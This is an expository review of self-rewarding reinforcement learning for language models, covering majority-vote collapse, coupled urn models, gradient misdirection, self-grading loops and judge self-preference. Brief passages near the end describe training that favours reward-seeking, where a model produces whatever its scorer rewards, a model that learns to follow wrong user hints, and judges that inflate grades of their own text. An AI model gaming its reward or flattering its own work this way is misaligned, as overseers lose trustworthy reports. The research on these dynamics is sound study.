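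The good result for self-certainty may not carry over to other models. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the only model in their comparison that kept improving under majority voting, collapsed after about 200 steps. Both teams used the same learning rate and 64 problems per step, but their models and problems differed. Two hundred steps was about 12 passes through the smaller data set and less than one through DAPO.

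### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also used how long a model takes to collapse as a test of whether it is worth training. Their Model Collapse Step is the number of majority-vote training steps before reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the fraction of sampled answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key.

Reward accuracy can be high even when the majority vote is wrong. If a model answers a question eight times, it might give 12 three times, the correct answer of 15 once, and four different wrong numbers. The vote picks 12, so the reward is wrong for the three 12s and the 15 but right for the other four answers, and reward accuracy is 50%. If all eight answers were 12, it would be zero. Reward accuracy below 1% across a whole data set therefore requires a model that is almost unanimous and almost always wrong. The Model Collapse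 Step marks the end of a collapse, and accuracy on new problems starts to fall much earlier.

He and colleagues measured the Model Collapse Step for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They then trained the same models with labelled answers and recorded how much each improved on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later tended to improve more. The Model Collapse Step also predicted this improvement better than the gap between a model's accuracy in one attempt and its success rate in 256. To save time, the researchers ran the collapse test with one problem per weight update, which made the models collapse sooner but left their ranking fairly stable. This version of the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with labelled answers.

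This evidence is promising but limited. In the fast version, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. The correlation across the seven models could come mostly from the difference between these two groups, and would then be little help in choosing between two good models. He and colleagues describe the test as needing no answer key, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the true one. Someone without labels would have to watch for a substitute, such as near-total agreement.

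### Models that write their own problems

A training loop can generate its own questions as well as its rewards. In R-Zero, one model writes problems and another solves them, and the solver is rewarded for matching the most common of its own answers. The problem-writing model receives the highest reward when the solver's confidence is about 50%. This target makes sense because a policy gradient gets the strongest learning signal when about half the answers receive a reward.

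But the target also selects questions on which the vote is unreliable. If a solver's confidence were perfectly calibrated, an answer it gave half the time would be correct half the time, so about half the pseudo-labels on these questions would be wrong. Real solvers can do better when their wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, but this advantage shrinks if training makes the solver more confident without making it more accurate. The writer must also produce harder problems as the solver improves, and the majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems. Both effects should lower pseudo-label accuracy from one iteration to the next, even while the solver is still improving.

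The writer's reward doesn't protect against this. A hard question whose leading answer is correct earns the same reward as a badly worded question whose leading answer is wrong, if the solver is equally unsure about both. Some related systems change the writer's incentive. SQLM rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and CPMobius rewards changes in the solver's performance. SeRL doesn't reward the writer and filters its problems instead. All three still base the solver's reward on the solver's own outputs. Absolute Zero instead checks programming answers by running code.

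In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn of "curriculum collapse" and "feedback drift" in such systems. The writer, solver and scorer can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or declines. Decline is a particular concern when these loops use majority voting, because they constantly supply new and difficult problems, and Self-Rewarded Training declined soonest on a large, difficult set.

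### What predicts how long the gains last

**Dataset size** has the clearest controlled evidence. He and colleagues drew random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, and trained on each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. The split was the same across three random seeds. The model saw each problem 600 times with the smallest subset and only about once with the largest, so repetition did not cause the collapses. The stable runs still showed lock-in, as agreement on the 32-problem subset quickly approached 100%.

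**Initial accuracy** matters, but less consistently. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the DAPO problems that were easiest for the untrained model, and saw no collapse in three passes. But in He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter version of a Llama-based model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion one. Rahman and colleagues controlled for initial accuracy by choosing training problems for each model that it solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16, spread evenly over that range. All their models should therefore have started with similar accuracy on their own training problems, but only the mathematics-specialised one kept improving under majority voting.

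**Agreement between confidence and correctness** is a better candidate for what separates those models. The most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues' runs with three of the confidence rewards (probability and the two entropy rewards). Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse in all three, and the model's confidence correlated more strongly with its correctness in the same runs. For majority voting, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that pseudo-label accuracy kept falling in three Qwen3 models before performance dropped. Training stayed stable when they used an answer key to remove the wrong pseudo-labels.

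Rahman and colleagues tried to change this starting condition in Llama-3.2-3B. The standard instruction-tuned version gained nothing from majority voting. A version first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions with full reasoning, improved substantially. Training on the same text and then on solutions without the reasoning did not help. They attribute the improvement to reasoning that supports the final answer, as judged by another language model. The extra training probably also changed the model's accuracy, so the experiment does not isolate one cause.

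Training collapsed sooner with more samples per problem in the runs of He and colleagues. With 32 answers per problem, majority voting collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted the full pass. Although more samples make the vote more reliable, in these runs they also served as training data. If the leading answer has a 90% share, eight samples all agree 43% of the time and produce no update, whereas 32 samples all agree only 3% of the time. Larger groups therefore keep pushing the model towards unanimity for longer. Taking many votes but training on only some of the answers, as Zuo and colleagues did, would separate the two effects.

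**The learning rate** barely varied across these studies, which is the largest gap in this evidence. Shafayat, Rahman and He all used 10⁻⁶, and Zuo and colleagues started from a peak of half that. The closest available evidence comes from changing the number of weight updates. When He and colleagues split each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates, training with majority voting collapsed within 20 steps. They attribute this to outdated rewards, because later updates in a batch use answers from an earlier version of the model. But 20 such steps contain 1,280 updates, close to the 1,000 or so that the most stable setting lasted. Collapse may depend partly on how many times the weights are updated, and varying the learning rate would test this.

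### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that better engineering cannot prevent collapse under these rewards. Their tuning results strongly support this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, where the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The convergence theorem does not extend the conclusion to other cases, because it predicts that the model will lock in to its majority answer on a single question, which is harmless if that answer is right.

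Shafayat and colleagues rely on the more general point that giving the same answer to every prompt earns the maximum reward. A model that always answers each question correctly earns just as much. Once all the answers to a question agree, the vote no longer pushes the model in either direction. The reward therefore allows collapse but doesn't require it, and the runs on small data sets stopped at a separate fixed answer for each question instead.

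It also matters whether the pseudo-labels change during training. Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable, with similar gains, if the untrained model chose all the labels in advance. Rahman and colleagues deliberately used the model's own most common wrong answer as a fixed label for some problems. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from updating the labels as the model changes.

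Training can still collapse when the labels are fixed. In an extreme test, He and colleagues collected one batch of answers to 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards by majority vote, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero.

Several of the apparent exceptions were also short runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 80% on DAPO, but only for one pass of about 270 steps. The AIME 1983–2023 run ended after about 570 steps, roughly the step at which the DAPO run was peaking. The run on the easy third of DAPO lasted about 1,090 steps. Agreement settled near 90%, but Shafayat and colleagues accept that longer training could still cause collapse. The run ended before the step at which the MATH run began to fail, so it cannot show whether easier problems prevent collapse or only delay it.

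## Many questions sharing one set of weights

A language model answers every question with the same weights, so an update that changes its answer to one question also changes its answers to others. Two of the earlier results depend on this and would not happen if each question had its own urn. One run on the DAPO problems got worse before the model had seen any problem twice, and voting on MATH-500 taught a model to answer some questions that its initial vote had got wrong.

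### Interacting urns

Probability theorists model this kind of coupling with urns that influence one another. Take many urns, each holding n balls. To choose an urn's next ball, we copy a ball drawn from all the urns pooled together with probability a, and a ball from that urn alone with probability 1 − a. If red's share is x in this urn and m on average across all urns, the expected change in x is

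a(m − x)/(n + 1).

Each urn's share therefore moves towards the average. The average has no drift, because the drifts of the urns above and below it cancel out. In *Synchronization via Interacting Reinforcement* (2014), Dai Pra, Louis and Minelli proved that for any a above zero, all the urns converge to the same share. That share is random, as in a single Pólya's urn, but varies much less. If 100 urns each start with one ball of each colour, its standard deviation is about 0.03, compared with 0.29 for a single urn.

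Weak coupling has this effect slowly, because the gap between an urn and the average shrinks as n^(−a). At a = 0.1, halving the gap takes a thousandfold increase in balls. Crimaldi and colleagues later showed that the differences between urns shrink at the usual square-root rate only when a is above one half.

Voting changes the result. Suppose that an urn follows a majority of three of its own balls with probability 1 − a, and otherwise copies a ball from the pool as before. With f as the urn function for three votes, the drift is

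(1 − a)(f(x) − x) + a(m − x).

The first term pulls an urn towards its own leading colour, and the second pulls it towards the average. An even split, with half the urns leaning each way, is stable only when a is below 1/4. At a = 0.1, the two groups settle at 94% and 6% red. Above 1/4, any chance imbalance in the average grows until almost all the balls in every urn are the same colour.

Red can stand for the correct answer to each question. A question with a 40% share of correct answers would lose them if it were the only question, because its share is below the single-question threshold. But if the average across questions is 70%, its share rises when a exceeds about 0.14. The same coupling would lower the share of a question that starts at 60% if the average were 30%. Red could also stand for a habit, such as ending every answer with the number 1.

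All of this applies to language models only by analogy. Training a model on one question affects its answers to others through the shared weights, much more for some pairs of questions than for others, and nobody can determine a single value of a. But researchers can measure how the updates from different questions add up.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

A question's gradient is the direction in which training on that question would move the weights. The update from a batch is the sum of its questions' gradients. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compares the update from a majority vote with the one an answer key would give on the same sampled answers. The two differ only on questions where the vote is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang, who wrote the paper, split the voting update into two parts:

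G_vote = (1 − β) G_key + E.

E is the part at right angles to the answer-key update. The shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the answer-key update that voting leaves out, and by itself it only slows learning. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_key, and it measures how far voting pushes the model away from the direction of the answer-key update.

Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors add up. If B vectors of equal length have no common direction, their sum is only about √B times as long as one of them, like the distance covered by someone taking steps at random. If they share a direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between the answer-key gradients of different questions, and ρ_e the average alignment between the errors. If the vote is wrong on a fraction ε of the questions, then

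R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e)/(1 + (B − 1)ρ_g),

where s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of an error and of an answer-key gradient. With ρ_e = 0, the misdirection vanishes in large batches however often the vote is wrong. With ρ_e above zero, it levels off at a value that no batch size can reduce.

To see the difference, suppose half the votes are wrong, the errors are as long as the answer-key gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02. The misdirection is then:

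| Questions in the batch | Errors with no common direction | Errors as aligned as the answer-key gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the simplest case, a scorer reverses each reward independently with probability ε, and the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the update an answer key would give. That factor is the scorer's Youden's index, so the result agrees with Rad and colleagues' finding that random errors slow learning without reversing it.

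### Gradient measurements on five models

The team measured gradients in three Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for every sampled answer, which let them recompute the update under any reward without sampling again. They compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for those 90 degrees apart and negative for those further apart.

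Even two answer-key updates are far from parallel if they come from different questions, with cosines from 0.37 to 0.84 across the models. A voting update on one half of the questions agreed about as well with an answer-key update on the other half. After correction for the noise from using a limited number of questions, the cosine between the voting and answer-key updates was within about 0.01 of 1 in every model. The estimates for the two Llama models are less precise and are also compatible with an angle of about 20 degrees.

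The voting errors had almost no common direction. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between answer-key gradients was 0.022 on questions where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the voting errors, the figures were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

A wrong vote also had little effect on its own question. In the three models where the team measured this, a question's own gradient supplied less than 1% of the change in its output in batches of 64 to 128 questions. That percentage understates the effect, because the measure of change tracks the effect's square. It grew a hundredfold when the step grew tenfold. A share of 0.38% corresponds to an effect about 6% as large as the whole batch's. In a batch of eight, the question's own share was between 3% and 30%.

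In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the comparison included 76 questions on which the vote was wrong. On 82% of them, the voting update still increased the expected rate of correct answers, at least for a small step. The other questions in the batch pushed the model towards the correct answer almost exactly as strongly as they would have with an answer key.

But these comparisons leave out 92 of the batch's 256 questions, because all 16 sampled answers to each one received the same reward under the answer key, which produces no gradient. If all 16 are wrong, voting still rewards the most common error. With these questions included, the corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Voting still pointed in the right direction on average, but with considerably more noise.

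Some of the agreement may also have little to do with mathematics. At the first training step, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses contained no final answer that the software could read. These responses get no reward from either the vote or the answer key, so both train the model to finish in the required format. In the run with an answer key, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% within eight steps.

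### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

In another test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the team corrupted the answer key's rewards in two ways. The first reversed rewards at random. The second reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, so the mistakes favoured short answers on every question. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true answer-key update.

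| Rewards reversed | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates can exceed 1 through sampling error, and the random result at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. With 30% of rewards reversed by length, training would on average move the model slightly away from correct answers. Youden's index is calculated from the number of mistakes, regardless of what they have in common, so it can be well above zero in both columns.

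However, the alignment between errors doesn't predict the damage by itself. The errors of a reward model, a separate network trained to score answers, were even more aligned than the errors based on length, but the update from its scores still had a cosine of 0.98 with the update from the answer key. Shared errors do the most harm when they are also large and point away from the update that correct answers produce.

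### Why the result is local

Wilson and colleagues call their result local because it compares two updates from the same set of weights, so it doesn't imply that a whole run with voting ends where a run with an answer key would. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways, with the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the majority answer out of 64 was correct on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems with voting and 84.5% with the answer key, up from 74.7% before training. Doubling the number of questions per batch did not close the gap at step 10, so noise within each batch is probably not the cause.

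Small errors might instead build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the voting errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the answer-key gradients. If 0.03 is typical of longer runs, vector addition implies that the accumulated error would start growing in proportion to the number of steps after about 33 steps, but would still be only around a tenth as large as the accumulated signal. To cause a collapse, the errors would have to become larger or more aligned during training. These runs lasted only 26 steps, and entropy in the voting run was already rising sharply after step 15.

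The runs give direct evidence that coupling can correct a wrong majority. Almost none of the hardest MATH-500 problems were in the training data, and the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training by voting, the majority was right on 13 of these 66 (20%), whereas resampling alone would change about 7%. Three of the 68 majorities that had been right became wrong, no more than resampling would produce.

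### How one habit spreads to every question

Wrong answers to different questions usually have little in common. If the model favours 12 on one question and 7/3 on another, the resulting updates to the shared weights largely cancel. But if the model habitually answers 1, the weights move in much the same direction each time that answer is rewarded, so the updates add up.

Suppose 40% of questions each produce a push of length one in an unrelated direction, while 2% each produce a push of the same length towards answering 1. After n questions, the unrelated pushes add up to a length of about √(0.4n), and the pushes towards 1 add up to 0.02n. The two totals are equal after 1,000 questions. After 10,000, the total towards 1 is about three times as large, at 200 compared with 63.

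The 2% has to be a net figure, since training discourages the answer 1 whenever it appears and loses the vote. A constant answer usually loses while the model can solve most questions. On hard questions, the model's guesses may be so scattered that a default answer needs only a few votes to win. This may be why the runs that ended in a constant answer tended to involve large, difficult question sets, but testing this would require tracking how much training encourages or discourages the constant answer throughout a run.

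Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the spread of such habits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows a certain trait and 0 if not, and let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The trait's overall frequency T then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. The trait becomes more common if the answers that show it gain probability on average, whether or not the trait earned the reward. The equation is exact, but it is a form of bookkeeping. It needs the new probabilities as an input, so it cannot explain why one question's update changes the answers to another.

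They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers, so this was not a self-scoring loop. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. In runs where it was right at least half the time, the habit of following it spread to a separate set of questions, where the model followed almost every wrong hint after 100 updates. Following the hint must have been an easier way for such a small model to earn the reward than doing the arithmetic.

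Chance can also determine which habit spreads, much as it determines the common share of interacting urns. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting weights, on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The model rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Each run ended with a somewhat different persona, such as a human-like speaker with feelings, a Party loyalist or a model that praised its own draft as complete and well structured. Within a run, answers to different questions were largely consistent. Interacting urns would produce this pattern too, though Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project.

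### Repeated questions and fresh ones

The experiments on data size seem at first to contradict the gradient measurements. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* recommends fresh and varied questions because errors on a repeated question can accumulate. But on DAPO, He et al. found that training stayed stable on small subsets and collapsed on larger ones.

The two results concern different kinds of failure. In a small subset, each question comes up often enough for its own small push to add up, and the model locks in to a separate answer for each. Once the sampled answers to each question all agree, the updates stop. The model may have locked in many wrong answers by then, but the shared push towards one answer for everything has also stopped.

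In the largest subset, the model sees each problem about once, so training doesn't repeatedly reinforce a wrong answer to the same question. This limits lock-in on individual answers. But each step brings new questions on which the model's answers still disagree, so the updates continue, and any habit they reinforce in common accumulates for as long as the run lasts.

This explanation fits both sets of experiments, but no single experiment has tested it. A good test would be to train on small and large sets for the same number of updates that contain disagreement, instead of the same number of steps. The small set should still be more stable if repetition itself protects the model, but the difference should mostly disappear if the small set is stable only because it runs out of such updates.

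He and colleagues also argue that training on small sets can avoid collapse even when all the model's initial preferences are wrong. Their model locked in to wrong answers on 32 training problems, yet improved on unseen ones. Training on wrong votes can help if the rewarded answers contain more careful reasoning than the rejected ones, or simply reach a readable conclusion more often. Detecting both the lock-in and the improvement would require testing on both sets of problems.

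### Why varied training favours general strategies

Strategies accumulate in the same way as answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its scorer rewards and produces that.

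A small model shows why variety should have this effect. Suppose training rotates through M environments. Each has a specialised strategy that works only there, which the model uses with probability s, and one general strategy works everywhere, which the model uses with probability g. A policy gradient raises the logit of a successful strategy in proportion to how often the model uses it. A specialised strategy gets this push in only one step out of M, so its logit rises at an average rate proportional to s/M. The general strategy gets a push at every step, so its logit rises in proportion to g. The general strategy gains on the others if

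M > s/g.

If the model initially uses the specialised strategies 5% of the time and the general one 0.1% of the time, the general strategy gains on them when there are more than 50 environments. This advantage reinforces itself, because the general strategy becomes more common relative to the specialised ones. With fewer than 50 environments, the specialised strategies increase their lead.

The boundary M = s/g is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of reward-seeking, has a nearly straight boundary on the same kind of plot. In that model too, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

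The interacting urns also combine a local and a shared influence, and the parameter *a* sets the strength of the shared part, as *M* does in the model of strategies. But in linear urns both colours follow the same rule, so coupling makes the urns agree without favouring either colour. In the model of strategies, coupling favours the general strategy because it is the only one that gets a push from every environment.

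In a self-scoring loop, each question can count as an environment. Sound reasoning and always giving the same answer are both general strategies, so variety can help either. If a general strategy works in only a fraction q of the environments, and we ignore the penalties it receives elsewhere, the condition becomes qM > s/g. For the strategy of always answering 1, scored with an answer key, q is the fraction of questions whose correct answer is 1, which training cannot change. If a majority vote does the scoring instead, q is the fraction of questions on which 1 already wins, and it grows as the model answers 1 on more questions.

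## Models that judge their own answers

Majority voting only works when many samples can reach the same final answer. A request for a cover letter has no such answer, so researchers often have the model grade its own outputs instead. Unlike a vote, a grade doesn't have to depend on how common an output is. Training on these grades is rich-get-richer only if the model gives higher grades to text it is likely to write.

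### Self-rewarding, step by step

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the procedure that most later work modifies. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. Each later round then went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
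3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It grades each answer three times, and the software takes the average.
4. The software pairs the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one, and discards the pair if the grades are equal.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs, makes the first answer more probable relative to the second.
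6. The updated model becomes both the writer and the judge for the next round.

The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The last column shows how often the model's grades put two human-written answers in the same order as human raters did.

| Model | Win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
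| After training on human data | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one self-graded round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two self-graded rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, since evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher. The judge also improved, though most of its skill came from the human grading examples, which had already raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%.

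Accuracy on tests with answer keys mostly fell over the same two rounds. It dropped from 57.5% to 53.1% on hard science questions and from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics, but stayed level on a broad test of knowledge. The training prompts had little to do with these tests, so some loss was likely. Even so, a rising win rate is poor evidence that accuracy has improved.

Two rounds are also too few to reveal a slow lock-in. The loop was not fully closed either, because another company's model, Claude 2, helped determine when to stop training in each round.

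### Later variants and longer runs

After the first stage, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained the model to write better answers but not to grade them better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own written judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. DPO then trains the model on those choices as well.

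Over four rounds, self-rewarding with a meta-judge raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, self-rewarding reached 35.5%. Both methods favored the shorter of two similarly graded answers, which kept the average answer close to 2,000 characters.

It is less clear that the meta-judge made the grades more accurate. On 170 test pairs, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time, compared with 53% without the meta-judge, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The meta-judge also picked the judgment with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. Raising every grade equally favours no answer, but it leaves little room at the top of the scale to tell good answers apart.

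Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran five rounds of self-scored training, and accuracy fell sharply. They used smaller models, which were poor at grading answers in writing, and training on written grades lowered performance in the first round. Their main runs instead scored each answer by how much more probable it was under the current model than under the original. Llama-3's average accuracy on five tests with answer keys was 81.0% after one round and 68.6% after five. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds.

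This score rewards answers whose probability has risen, whether or not they are common. Under the exponential update, each round multiplies the change in an answer's log-odds from the original model by 1 + 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Any shift that the first stage of training caused, useful or not, therefore keeps growing. This may be part of why the runs deteriorated, although each round of real DPO training makes only part of this update.

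CREAM ranks the candidate answers with both the current model and the previous one, and calculates the fraction C of pairs that both models put in the same order. Training then gives weight C to the current model's order and 1 − C to the reverse. With this change, Llama-3's accuracy was still 82.7% after five rounds.

The reason for the improvement is not obvious. C averaged only 0.39 in the first round, so training gave more weight to the reversed preferences than to the originals. In later rounds C was above 0.8, but high agreement between two versions of a model is weak evidence of accuracy because both may make the same mistake.

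*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that diversity loss can also stall the loop. As training went on, the best and worst candidates became more alike, and the gap between the scores an outside judge gave them shrank ninefold. A model trained with DPO learns little from a pair of nearly identical answers. The team therefore took many of the rejected answers from the original model and some of the preferred ones from a briefly trained next version.

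With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 19.7% to 29.4%. Using the old rejected answers alone gave 29.1% but took four rounds instead of two. There was almost no benefit in a 70-billion-parameter model (33.7% against 32.9%). Another variant, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), has the model grade each step of a mathematical solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics.

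### When familiarity outweighs quality

Suppose the grade of answer i is its true quality v_i plus a bonus for familiarity, c log p_i, where p_i is the judge's own probability of writing that answer. The exponential update multiplies p_i by exp(grade/β), so the new probability q_i is proportional to

p_i^(1 + c/β) × exp(v_i/β).

The feedback exponent is therefore 1 + c/β. If c is zero, the process is ordinary selection by a fixed score. Any positive c puts the exponent above 1.

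With two answers, let d be the difference in quality and L the log-odds of the inferior answer. After one round,

L_new = (1 + c/β)L − d/β.

The inferior answer gains whenever cL > d, or equivalently when its odds exceed e^(d/c). No matter how small c is, an inferior answer that is common enough will win. This threshold doesn't depend on the penalty strength β, so a stronger penalty slows the process without changing which answer wins.

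For example, let d be 0.2 grade points, c be 0.5 and β be 1. The threshold odds are e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a share of 60%. An inferior answer that starts at 70% rises to 74%, 80% and 87% in the first three rounds and reaches 98% after five. One that starts at 55% falls to 25% over the same five rounds. If c were 0.05, the threshold would be a share of 98%, so the familiarity bonus would keep an inferior answer growing only if it already dominated.

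The rule is exact for the exponential update when grades have this form, but only approximate for self-rewarding with DPO. The latter pairs the best answer with the worst using only the order of the grades, so a small familiarity bonus has no effect unless it changes which answer ranks first or last.

c must be adjusted for length because it applies to a text's total log-probability, while studies of judges usually measure familiarity as an average per token. Suppose the grade rises by k points for each unit of average log-probability. For two answers of n tokens each, c is then k/n, and the worse answer wins if its average log-probability is higher by more than d/k. With k = 1 and d = 0.2, it wins if its perplexity is more than about 18% lower than the other's.

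### A convergence theorem without a quality term

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that a loop of this kind converges. The grade in their model is the log-probability of the text, which is a confidence reward with c = 1 and no quality term. Their training loss gives a feedback exponent of 1 + 1/β, and the theorem requires β to be no more than about 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per round. With 10,000 samples, the exponent is at least about 100, enough to turn a 51:49 lead into about 98:2 in a single round.

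The theorem counts a prompt as a failure if the model does not give high probability to its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the terms used here, Fu and colleagues prove lock-in and treat it as success, which is reasonable only if the model's initially most likely answer is usually correct.

They also conclude that the influence of the initial model decays exponentially. This can be true only of the model's confidence. Raising every probability to the same power keeps the answers in the same order, so with exact updates the most probable answer at the start is still the most probable at the end.

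Even for confidence, the bound is weaker than it appears, because extra rounds can at most halve it. Apart from a common factor, the bound is the sum of 1/√m and a term that starts at √κ and shrinks with each round. Here m is the lowest probability the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, including the start, and κ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the favourite's initial probability. By these definitions κ cannot exceed 1/m, so the shrinking term is never larger than 1/√m.

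### Measurements of self-preference and familiarity

Applying the quality-plus-familiarity condition to a real loop requires knowing c, the amount by which a grade rises with the judge's own log-probability when quality is equal. Researchers have more often measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text over text by other models or people. In ordinary self-rewarding, one model writes all the candidates, so a bonus for its own text would go to every candidate and cancel out. A bonus for familiarity would still favour the model's more typical answers.

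Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favoured them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary.

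This is good evidence that authorship can affect grades, but the study did not have people rate the quality of the summaries. The study also concerns a kind of bonus that cancels in most self-rewarding loops, though it would not cancel in the temporal variant if a judge could tell its current answers from those of the original model.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) examined how familiarity affects a judge model's preferences. The study used human votes on pairs of chatbot answers and calculated each answer's perplexity under the judge, which is low for familiar text. Four of the six judges tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also depended on perplexity more than people did.

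Two studies from 2026 suggest that familiarity explains only part of what judges prefer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* sorted outputs by their perplexity for nine judges. In the most familiar (lowest-perplexity) quarter, the self-preference ratio (1 means no self-preference) was still 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was also stronger for longer outputs on both tests, which is a concern for training loops whose answers get longer each round.

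*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined pairs of answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. In one comparison, the Chinese answer was always correct and the English one always wrong, which held the difference in correctness constant. This is close to the measurement needed to test the condition, but a correlation does not give the size of the effect in grade points.

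Estimating c directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect many answers from one model that human experts rate as equally good, have the same model grade them, and fit a line to the grades as a function of log-probability. They would need to control for answer length, which affects both grades and log-probability.

### When a model's own answers really are better

A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Wataoka and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing models' judgments with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.52, was the largest self-preference score of the eight models in the study.

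But a perfect judge could score even higher on this measure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If one human vote in ten is a mistake, GPT-4's answer was better in about 97% of the pairs, and most votes for the other model were errors. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99.7% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 22% of the votes against it, for a score of 0.78. The assumed error rate is only an illustration, but it shows that an accurate judge can appear biased on this measure when one model is much stronger than its rivals.

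Quality cannot explain all of the results, however. In the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, two models each wrote a summary, and each gave a probability that its own was better. If both applied the same standard, the two probabilities would add up to 1. On average, they added up to more than 1 for every pair of models.

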